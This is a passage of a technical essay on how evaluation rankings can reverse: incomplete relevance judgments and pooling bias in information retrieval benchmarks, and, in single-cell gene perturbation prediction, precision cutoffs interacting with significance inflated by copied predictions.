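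AP also needs many queries to detect small gaps. Roitero and colleagues used a method from Sakai to estimate how many queries would give an 80% chance of detecting a given gap in AP at the 5% level. For a 1999 TREC evaluation with 50 queries, the estimates were 21 queries for a gap of 0.2, 78 for 0.1 and 304 for 0.05.

They also checked how using fewer queries affects significance. With random subsets, the usual error was to miss a difference that was significant on the full set. New significant differences were uncommon, and significant results in the opposite direction from the full set were rare. But with the worst 250 of the 1,153 queries, more pairs had significant results in the opposite direction than in the same direction. A significance test assumes that the queries are a random sample from the population of interest, so it cannot correct for a bad selection.

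The test cannot detect a systematic reversal for a similar reason. In the earlier example, system B leads system A on P@10 by 0.08 with 3,000 items but trails with 14,100. With 500 queries on the smaller collection and a standard deviation of 0.25, t is about 7 and the confidence interval for B's lead runs from 0.06 to 0.10. This interval doesn't show how B's lead would change with n or K, because both were the same for every query.

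Cormack and Lynam, in *Statistical Precision of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, treat the documents as a sample too. They compute confidence intervals for AP with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. These intervals account for chance in which documents the collection contains. However, they describe collections similar to the original, so they would not reveal a change in model rankings caused by moving to a much larger collection.

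Running the same paired test at several cutoffs makes it more useful. In the example with 3,000 items, A's lead of roughly 0.1 at P@1 hints at the later reversal. If the two systems' results are independent, the per-query gap at P@1 has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the lead would be hard to distinguish from chance with 50 queries (t ≈ 1.2) but fairly clear with 500 (t ≈ 3.7).

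## Experiments that vary how many results are judged

Missing relevance judgments cause errors that recur on every query, so adding queries cannot correct them. At TREC-8, the 1999 TREC evaluation, judging about 525,000 documents for each of 50 queries would have taken 26 million judgments, but the assessors made 86,830. They judged only the pooled top 100 results per query from 71 of the 129 submitted runs (a run is one system's results for all the queries) and counted every other document as irrelevant.

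Assessors have judged all of a pooled run's first ten results, but a later system may return documents that nobody has judged. Suppose five of the pooled run's first ten results are relevant, while the later system returns four relevant documents, two irrelevant ones and four unjudged ones. If unjudged documents count as irrelevant, the pooled run has the higher P@10, 0.5 to 0.4. If assessors then judge those four documents and find three relevant, the later system leads by 0.7 to 0.5.

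Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, call the share of a system's first K results without judgments its hole rate. The true score is then

**P@K = measured P@K + hole rate × share of the holes that are relevant**

The newcomer has a hole rate of 0.4 and trails by 0.1, so it is really ahead if more than a quarter of its holes are relevant. The formula also holds for averages over queries if the last term is calculated over the holes from all queries together.

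*BEIR* (2021), a benchmark that combines many search tasks, reports a reversal in model rankings, though in NDCG over the first ten results rather than precision. On the COVID-19 collection, the dense retrieval model ANCE had a hole rate (the share of retrieved results with no relevance judgment) of 14.4% and scored 0.654, slightly below BM25. The researchers then judged 980 previously unjudged query-document pairs without knowing which system had retrieved them. ANCE's score rose to 0.735, which was 0.067 above BM25's.

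The top model can stay first even after many missing judgments are added. On Touché 2020, a collection of arguments about controversial questions, at least half of the documents that the tested models retrieved had no judgments, because the pool held only the top five results from 12 submissions. Thakur and colleagues added the missing judgments and removed documents of fewer than 20 words. The neural models' NDCG rose by up to 0.52, but BM25 still came first.

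### Judging beyond the first K results

Once every system's first K results have been judged, judging more documents doesn't change P@K. It can still change NDCG, which divides the credit a system earns for its results by the credit a perfect ordering would earn. A newly found relevant document can increase the perfect ordering's credit even if no system returned it.

On a single query, this divides every system's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged, but the order can change when scores are averaged over several queries. Suppose there are two queries with one known relevant document each. System C ranks the first query's relevant document 1st and the second query's 3rd, while system D ranks them 2nd and 1st. Assessors then find another relevant document for the second query, which neither system ranks in its top ten.

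| System | NDCG at 10 before | NDCG at 10 after | P@10 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.750 | 0.653 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.815 | 0.622 | 0.1 |

D loses more because it did better on the second query, which now counts for less. Organisers can guarantee that the results used by a metric are judged, but not that its divisor will stay fixed. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection for searching across languages, pooled at least the top 20 results of each run so that NDCG at 20 would include no unjudged results for those runs. The NDCG values could still change if someone found more relevant documents.

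### Pools in large collections

In a collection of 25 million web pages, assessors would have to judge roughly the top 4,800 results of each run to match the depth of the TREC-8 pool relative to the size of its collection.

In their 2007 paper on the limits of pooling, Buckley and colleagues argue that pools too shallow for the size of the collection make the judgments biased as well as incomplete. Most systems rank documents that contain the query's words near the top. In a small collection these documents soon run out and others enter the pool, but a large collection has enough to fill it, so assessors never see relevant documents that use different words.

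The evidence comes from AQUAINT, a collection of about 1.03 million news articles. TREC had used the same 50 queries on an older collection about half that size. On average, a word from the query's title occurred in 59% of the known relevant documents in the older collection and in 72% of those in AQUAINT. The share was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 queries.

One unusual run took its search terms from documents that assessors had found relevant in the older collection, instead of relying on the query's own words. It contributed 2,750 documents to the AQUAINT pool, including 405 relevant ones that no other run contributed. Title words occurred in only 53% of these 405. Without these documents in the pool, the run's mean AP would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266, so a similar system tested a year later would have received far too low a score.

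The two collections differed in more than size. The AQUAINT pool included 55 results from each run instead of 100, and different assessors judged it. But the number of judgments per query was about the same, and the unusual run is direct evidence that relevant documents of the neglected kind existed.

The standard check for this problem removes the relevant documents that only one group found and measures how far that group's scores fall. It can miss a bias that all the groups share. On a TREC collection of 25 million web pages, scores fell by only 3.9% on average, which seemed acceptable. But most of the runs used only the topic's title words as the query, and even at rank 1,000 an average title word occurred in about 68% of the results.

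Large collections can also have too many relevant documents. In 2021, TREC's Deep Learning track moved to a passage collection nearly 16 times as large as its previous one. *Too many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) reports that the assessors ran out of budget before finding an adequate sample of the relevant documents, so the judgments are unsuitable for evaluating new systems. *What Gets Measured Gets Done* (Voorhees) reports that more than half of the judged documents were relevant for 40 of the 57 queries.

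P@10 did not help distinguish the runs because they easily reached the maximum score on many queries, as the score-distribution model predicts for large collections. When systems return only relevant results in their first ten, judging those ten cannot separate them.

The following year, the organisers chose harder queries, judged only one passage from each group of near-duplicates, and dropped any query for which at least half of the first passages judged were relevant (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*). They have more confidence in the resulting 76 queries. But this selection leaves out queries with many good answers, so the ranking may not apply to those.

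### Old judgments and neural systems

Neural systems can find relevant documents that share few words with the query, which makes them a hard test for old pools. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) imitated an old collection using the 2019 Deep Learning track in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*. They pooled the top ten results from a random half of the traditional runs and ranked the other runs using only the judgments for those results. For comparison, they did the same with half of the neural runs. The table gives Kendall's tau between these rankings and the ranking from the full judgments, all by NDCG at 10.

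| Pool | Neural runs, documents | Neural runs, passages | Traditional runs, documents | Traditional runs, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the traditional runs | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Half of the neural runs | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Traditional pools often made neural systems look worse than they were. Pool size may explain some of this, because each task had only 11 traditional runs but 26 or 27 neural ones. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger and more varied set of runs could have made the traditional pools more reliable.

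Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested a much deeper pool in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* They ran three neural systems and two versions of BM25 on the TREC-8 collection, then pooled the top 50 results from each of these systems and from each of 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool. Assessors judged 3,842 new documents and found only 158 relevant. Kendall's tau between the rankings of all 134 runs before and after the new judgments were added was 0.9991 for P@10 and 0.9933 for mean AP.

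These values correspond to about 4 and 30 reversals among 8,911 pairs. Most pairs compare two old runs, so the low totals could hide errors in ranking the neural systems. But about 400 pairs involve a neural system, so even if all 4 P@10 reversals were among them, the old judgments would have ordered 99% of those pairs correctly.

The neural systems, trained on a different collection, were fairly weak, and two of the three had a lower mean AP than plain BM25. A better-adapted system might have found more unjudged relevant documents, but Voorhees and colleagues think it unlikely that any system would find enough of them, and rank them high enough, to get a seriously unfair score.

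They attribute the disagreement with Yilmaz and colleagues to the quality of the pools. The TREC-8 pool was ten times as deep and included results from searches that people guided by hand. Shallow pools are an efficient way to compare existing systems over many queries, but they leave more of later systems' results unjudged.

Newer benchmarks often have far fewer judgments per query than TREC-8. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) re-examined parts of two popular benchmarks, using results from 25 retrieval systems. Two copies of a language model generated arguments for and against the relevance of each text, and people decided the 3.5% of cases where the copies still disagreed. This added 29,824 relevant texts to the original 6,976, and Ban and colleagues report that the missing judgments had distorted the ranking of systems. The labels' balanced accuracy (the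 average of the accuracies on relevant and irrelevant texts) was 95.2%. Because irrelevant texts are much more common, even a small error rate on them means that some of the additions are probably mistakes.

Judging every result would not keep a test collection valid forever. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), by Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, describes a study in which eight researchers rejudged documents from the 2019 Deep Learning track. The new ranking of systems had a tau of 0.897 with the old one, but some models fell sharply, especially commercial language models and models trained to imitate them. Parry and colleagues suspect that repeated use of the same benchmark has fitted some models to the original assessors' opinions.

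### Pools that grow with each new system

If judgments are cheap, an evaluator can judge any results that lack judgments whenever a new system is added. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 judge each system's top 100 results and reused its earlier judgments for documents already in the pool. At their company, 766,350 judgments for 62 configurations of a news search system cost about $800.

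Under this procedure, a system's P@10 cannot change once the system has entered the pool, but its average NDCG can. Nelson and colleagues tested how much this affects rankings, using 11 systems on four datasets. For each dataset, they added the systems in 500 random orders, growing the pool from 1 system to 11, and checked after each step whether any pair had switched order on NDCG@10.

| Dataset | Orders with at least one reversal | Final gap between the pairs that reversed |
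|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0% | – |
| TREC-COVID | 0% | – |
| FinRAGBench-V | 1.4% | 0.0006 |
| FiQA | 53.8% | 0.00001 and 0.0001 |

No pair with a final gap of more than 0.001 reversed. The high FiQA figure comes almost entirely from one pair that was practically tied.

Skipping the new judgments distorted the results more. When Nelson and colleagues counted documents contributed by only one family of models as irrelevant, 19 pairs of systems changed order across the datasets. The largest drop in any system's score was 0.055.

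A stable ranking can still be wrong, because reusing judgments also preserves the judge's mistakes. On P@10, the language model's judgments and the published human ones ordered 190 of 220 pairs the same way. The human judgments were sparse on some datasets, so the model's errors don't account for all 30 disagreements. In a separate test on TREC-8, Voorhees compared P@10 rankings based on a language model's judgments with those based on the assessors' judgments. The tau between them was 0.883, and one of the 129 runs fell 26 places.

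### When the collection changes too

The guarantee for P@10 assumes that each system's list of results stays the same. Judging more documents doesn't change the lists, but adding documents to the collection does, and removing them can too. For example, Urbano, Marrero and colleagues (2012) cut a collection of 9,769 web pages to the 1,967 in their pools in *Overview of EIREX 2010*.

In the earlier normal example, system B leads system A on P@10 among 3,000 items but trails among 14,100, even if assessors judge every item at both sizes. Nelson and colleagues kept each collection fixed while the pool grew, so their experiment could not have detected this kind of reversal. Their company's collection held one month of news, and a year of news would produce different top-10 lists.

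Old judgments can still be useful if the systems search the enlarged collection again. Suppose the 3,000 items are a random sample of the 14,100 and the systems score items independently. On average, about 21% of each new top ten will be old items. These were also in the system's old top ten, so they already have judgments if the old pool covered both systems. Counting all the new items as irrelevant lowers A's P@10 from 0.78 to about 0.17 and B's from 0.67 to about 0.14. Both scores are far too low, but they still rank A above B, which is the correct order for the larger collection.

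These scores depend on only about two judged results per query, so the comparison needs many queries. The comparison also fails if the added documents differ from the old ones, as a later month's news would. One system might then return more of the new documents than the other and lose credit for the relevant ones.

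## A case from biology: precision rankings that change with the number of genes scored

A ranking can reverse when K changes, even if the collection, queries and relevance data stay the same. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) ranked eight methods by precision on the top 50 genes and again on up to 4,000. A different method came first in 26 of 30 comparisons.

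The methods predict how a cell responds when an experimenter switches off one gene, which can change the activity of hundreds of others. Laboratories measure these changes by suppressing the gene and counting each gene's RNA copies in individual cells. Doing this for every gene is too expensive, so researchers train models on some of these interventions, called perturbations, to predict the rest. In ranking terms, each perturbation is a query, the measured genes are the collection, and the genes whose activity actually changed are the relevant items.

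### Eight methods, six datasets

The six datasets contain 86 to 2,393 perturbations each and measure 5,060 to 18,080 genes. Panagopoulos and colleagues split the perturbations of each dataset into five parts, or folds, and tested every method on perturbations left out of its training data. Six datasets with five folds each give 30 rankings per metric and cutoff.

Two of the methods are baselines. One predicts the average of the untreated control cells, and the other predicts the average response in the training data, whatever the perturbation. The remaining six methods range from regression to neural networks.

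The cutoffs were 50, 100, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 genes. Two metrics, Precision and Overlap, compare the model's predicted list of changed genes with the list from the experiment. The other two, mean squared error and Pearson correlation, compare the predicted and measured sizes of the changes.

Under Precision, the winner changed between 50 genes and the largest cutoff in 86.7% of the 30 cases, and methods moved by 2.58 places on average. Reshuffling eight methods at random would change the winner 87.5% of the time and move each method by 2.63 places on average. The ranking at 50 genes therefore barely predicted the ranking at the largest cutoff. Under the other three metrics, the winner changed in at most 33.3% of cases, and methods moved by less than one place on average.

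Precision and Overlap agreed well at 50 genes, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83, but at 4,000 genes tau was only 0.03. Agreement between the two error-based metrics fell much less, from 0.77 to 0.66.

These changes could still be noise, so Panagopoulos and colleagues tested whether methods moved in the same direction across datasets. They reversed the signs of all the rank changes between two cutoffs in some of the six datasets, and repeated this for all 64 combinations of datasets. The p-value is the share of combinations that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. The test squares the average changes, so reversing all six datasets gives the same result as reversing none, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.03125.

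Precision reached this minimum for 12 of the 15 pairs of cutoffs. These 12 remained significant after correction for multiple testing, with an adjusted p-value of 0.039, and no other metric had a significant pair. The test cannot give a stronger result for any one pair, but six datasets provide only moderate evidence, and the 12 pairs are not independent because they share the same data. The lack of significant results for the other metrics is even weaker evidence, because with this correction no pair can be significant unless at least 10 of the 15 reach the minimum.

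### A denominator from the model's own list

Precision and Overlap come from cell-eval, a software package for scoring such models. For each gene, cell-eval compares the perturbed cells with the control cells using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank above those in the other. It keeps the genes that are significant at a false discovery rate of 5% and sorts them by the size of the change. It does this once with the measured cells and once with the model's predictions. If R is the number of genes in the measured list and M is the number in the model's list, the definitions are:

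**Overlap at N = genes shared by the first k of both lists / k, where k = min(N, R)**

**Precision at N = genes shared by the first k of both lists / k, where k = min(N, M)**

Overlap uses the same k for every model, but in Precision, k depends on how many genes the model predicts will change. Suppose 300 of 9,000 genes change in an experiment. Model A predicts that 5,000 genes will change, and model B predicts 400.

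| Cutoff N | Overlap of A | Overlap of B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10/50 = 0.20 | 8/50 = 0.16 | 10/50 = 0.20 | 8/50 = 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 60/300 = 0.20 | 45/300 = 0.15 | 120/1,000 = 0.12 | 56/400 = 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 60/300 = 0.20 | 45/300 = 0.15 | 220/4,000 = 0.055 | 56/400 = 0.14 |

B overtakes A on Precision because B's list stops at 400 genes, while A's grows to 1,000 and then 4,000. Overlap stops changing once N passes 300, and from there it equals R-precision for any model that lists at least 300 genes.

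Precision here also differs from ordinary P@K because the set of relevant genes changes with N. At a cutoff of 50, only the 50 strongest measured changes count as relevant, and at 1,000 all 300 do. For this reason alone, a model that identifies strong responses but misses weak ones can fall in the rankings as N increases.

*SCALE* (2026) and *PerturbDiff* (2026), which introduce new prediction models, also report versions of both metrics. *Lingshu-Cell* (2026) uses an overlap score whose cutoff is always the full number of significant genes in the measured data.

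In the experiments of Panagopoulos and colleagues, the models' lists were usually much longer than the measured ones:

| Cutoff N | Measured lists with at least N genes | Predicted lists with at least N genes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 95% |
| 4,000 | 6% | 94% |

The paper's introduction gives under 1% instead of 6%, but either way few measured lists are that long. The other three metrics are therefore stable partly because of how they are defined. All three stop at R, so raising N from 1,000 to 4,000 changes nothing for the 79% of perturbations with fewer than 1,000 measured genes. Only precision's cutoff actually rose to 4,000 for most perturbations.

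### Why the predicted lists are so long

Many models predict one average profile for each perturbation, but the Mann–Whitney test needs a group of cells. The usual solution is to copy the profile until there are as many rows as measured cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the winning team repeated its outputs to meet the scoring requirements.

The copies contain no new information, but the test treats each one as an independent cell. Panagopoulos and colleagues derive the effect on the test's standardized statistic, z. With c copies and m control cells,

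**z with c copies = z with one copy × √(c(m + 2) / B)**

**B = c + m + 1 − (c³ − c) / ((c + m)(c + m − 1))**

The last term of B, the standard correction for tied values, does not prevent the inflation. For 100 copies and 100 control cells, B is 175.9 and z grows by a factor of 7.62. Suppose a predicted value is higher than 60 of the 100 control values and lower than the other 40. With one copy, z is 0.34 and the p-value is 0.73. With 100 copies of the same prediction, z is 2.61 and the p-value is 0.009.

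When there are many more control cells than copies, the factor is close to √c. If the test uses all the control cells, the factor is about 10 for an average perturbation in the Jurkat dataset (105 perturbed and 12,013 control cells) and about 34 in the VCC dataset (1,221 and 38,176).

Copying a prediction can only magnify a difference that already exists, so if the prediction fell exactly in the middle of the control cells, z would be zero for any number of copies. z also grows with the number of real cells, and the measured lists come from as many cells as there are copies. The copies must therefore differ from real cells in some other way. The control-average baseline suggests how, since 69.2% of its gene predictions were significant even though it assumes that the perturbation has no effect.

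The likely reason is that an average differs from a typical cell. If the sequencing detects no RNA from a gene in 60% of control cells, the gene's average is still above zero, so a copy of the average ranks above at least 60% of the control cells. With the Jurkat numbers, z is then at least 3.5. Real cells with no response would vary like the control cells and give a z near zero. *OCCAM* (2026) notes that significance in cell-eval depends on both the number of cells and the variation between them. There are as many copies as measured cells, but the copies are all identical.

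A related error occurs with real cells, because many tests treat cells from the same biological sample as independent even though they resemble one another. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* reports that such tests found hundreds of significant genes in simulated data where the groups did not differ.

Across all methods, 67.1% of predictions (416.5 million of 620.9 million) were significant. Of these, 36.3 million predicted a change of less than about 7%. Removing them would help little, since 61% of all predictions would still be significant.

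A better analysis can keep false positives low. For Genentech's *BioReasoning Challenge 2026*, the organisers built 500 artificial perturbations from control cells and found no significant genes in 471 of them, while real perturbations had a median of 193 significant genes. The gap from 69.2% is very large, although the comparison is not exact because the organisers used a different statistical model and required a change of at least 1.5-fold.

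### Does the artifact explain the reversals?

Panagopoulos and colleagues are right to describe the inflated significance as only a contributing cause. In the example with models A and B, the order changes because one list is much shorter than the other. But about 94% of the predicted lists contained at least 4,000 genes, so at a cutoff of 4,000 most models had the same denominator on most perturbations.

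Unequal list lengths could still matter for one or two methods. If all the short lists came from a single method, nearly half of that method's lists would be short. The pooled figure may also hide differences between datasets, because the two smallest datasets together contain only 2.5% of the perturbations, but each counts as much as any other dataset in the sign-reversal test.

The order can also change when all the lists are equally long, if the models' precision curves cross between the two cutoffs. Suppose model C also predicts 5,000 significant genes. Its first 300 include 45 of the 300 relevant genes, compared with 60 for A, but its first 4,000 include 250, compared with 220 for A. A therefore has the higher Overlap (0.20 versus 0.15), while C has the higher Precision at 4,000 (0.063 versus 0.055).

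The top 4,000 genes also make up much of each dataset, 42% to 47% of all genes in the four largest and 79% in the smallest. If 300 of 9,000 genes are relevant, a random ordering gets a Precision at 4,000 of 0.033, and a perfect one gets 0.075. All the models' scores have to fit into this narrow range, so small differences in how the models order weak effects can decide the ranking.

Search engine evaluation provides a parallel that doesn't involve significance tests. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) compared metrics with users' stated preferences and found that agreement improved as the cutoff deepened, then levelled off and declined. Its explanation is that results further down the list may make two engines look more alike.

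Averaging across perturbations may also contribute. The maximum precision at 4,000 genes is ten times as high for a perturbation with 3,000 relevant genes as for one with 300, so perturbations with very large responses dominate the average at 4,000 but not at 50. The average at 4,000 therefore favours methods that do well on those perturbations.

Two changes to the scoring would separate these causes without retraining a model. The first is to drop the significance filter, sort all genes by predicted change, and use the same K and the same relevant genes for every method. If the order still reverses between 50 and 4,000 genes, inflated significance is not needed to explain the reversal. The second is to average the perturbations with large and small responses separately, which would then show whether the curves cross within each group.

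The second change keeps the filter but replaces the copies with more realistic cells, for example by adding the predicted change to randomly chosen control cells. The control-average baseline should then have almost no significant genes, which would confirm that the method works. If the other models' lists also shrink and the reversals disappear, then the reversals required the inflation.

Both results could be true. Inflated lists may cause Precision to be measured at a depth where the models' curves have already crossed. Under cell-eval's definition, the reversals would then not occur without the artifact, but the crossing curves would determine which methods move up or down in the ranking.

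The way a model produces cells can affect rankings. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Generative Models for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction*, Bhattacharya, Gensbigler and Karim changed only a model's output stage and found that standard metrics fell into three groups, whose rankings flipped as the sampled outputs became more varied. This result makes the second test worth running, but it does not show how much of the change in Precision comes from copying.

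Panagopoulos and colleagues suggest using an exact version of the Mann–Whitney test when a model makes only a few independent predictions. This would remove the need for copies, but with one prediction per gene, the test gives its most extreme result only when the predicted value is outside the range of the control cells. Averages rarely fall outside that range, so most predicted lists would probably be empty, and Precision leaves out perturbations with empty lists.

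### Reporting only 50 to 200 genes

For their final comparison, Panagopoulos and colleagues averaged the scores at 50, 100 and 200 genes. GO stands for Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions, and scFoundation is a model pretrained on single-cell data.

| Method | Precision | Overlap | Pearson correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with GO | 0.0720 | 0.0719 | 0.548 | 0.127 |
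| Random forest with scFoundation | 0.0661 | 0.0710 | 0.519 | 0.118 |
| GEARS (graph neural network) | 0.0629 | 0.0633 | 0.452 | 0.165 |
| Bilinear regression | 0.0615 | 0.0609 | 0.477 | 0.143 |
| Average training response | 0.0615 | 0.0665 | 0.489 | 0.124 |
| Ridge regression with scFoundation | 0.0606 | 0.0637 | 0.460 | 0.123 |
| LPM (neural network) | 0.0421 | 0.0442 | 0.267 | 0.251 |
| Average control cell | 0.0415 | 0.0469 | 0.332 | 0.146 |

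Small cutoffs make sense for a biologist who can follow up only a few dozen genes. They also reduce the effect of the artifact, because nearly all predicted lists are long enough to reach the cutoff and the top places go to the largest predicted changes. Panagopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that using small cutoffs does not correct the significance estimates.

However, they chose the range because rankings looked stable there, and rankings are more likely to stay stable over a fourfold change in K than over an eightyfold one. Their test also does not rule out systematic changes within the range. The three pairs of cutoffs that missed significance all had a p-value of 0.0625, the second-smallest value possible. Even if these are the three pairs within the range of 50 to 200, the evidence of reordering there is almost as strong as the test allows.

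The differences between methods are also small. The best method beats the average training response by 0.0105 in Precision, or about half a gene in a list of 50. The two random forests practically tie on Overlap. The table supports the conclusion that complex models had no clear advantage at their default settings, but it is weak evidence for the exact order of the methods. About a fifth of the perturbations had a response of 1,000 genes or more, and the table cannot show which method would best recover a response that large.

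Reporting Overlap with the full measured list would cover those cases, because its cutoff adapts to each response and is the same for every model. However, predictions that contain no information about individual perturbations can still raise this score. claudiachu99 explains in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* that the 2025 competition cut over-long predicted lists to the measured length, keeping the genes with the largest changes. The author's team raised the score to 0.32 on the training data by setting all control values near zero and predicting the same average profile for every perturbation. This gives highly expressed genes the largest apparent changes, and those genes are often significant in real experiments.

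The 2026 competition uses six metrics instead of three. According to the documentation of its scoring package, *cell_eval2*, one of them is the Jaccard index of the two gene sets, which is the number of genes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index has no K, but it still depends on the length of the model's list. If A lists 5,000 genes, including 245 of the 300 relevant ones, it scores 0.05, while B scores 0.09 with a list of 400 genes that includes 56 relevant ones.
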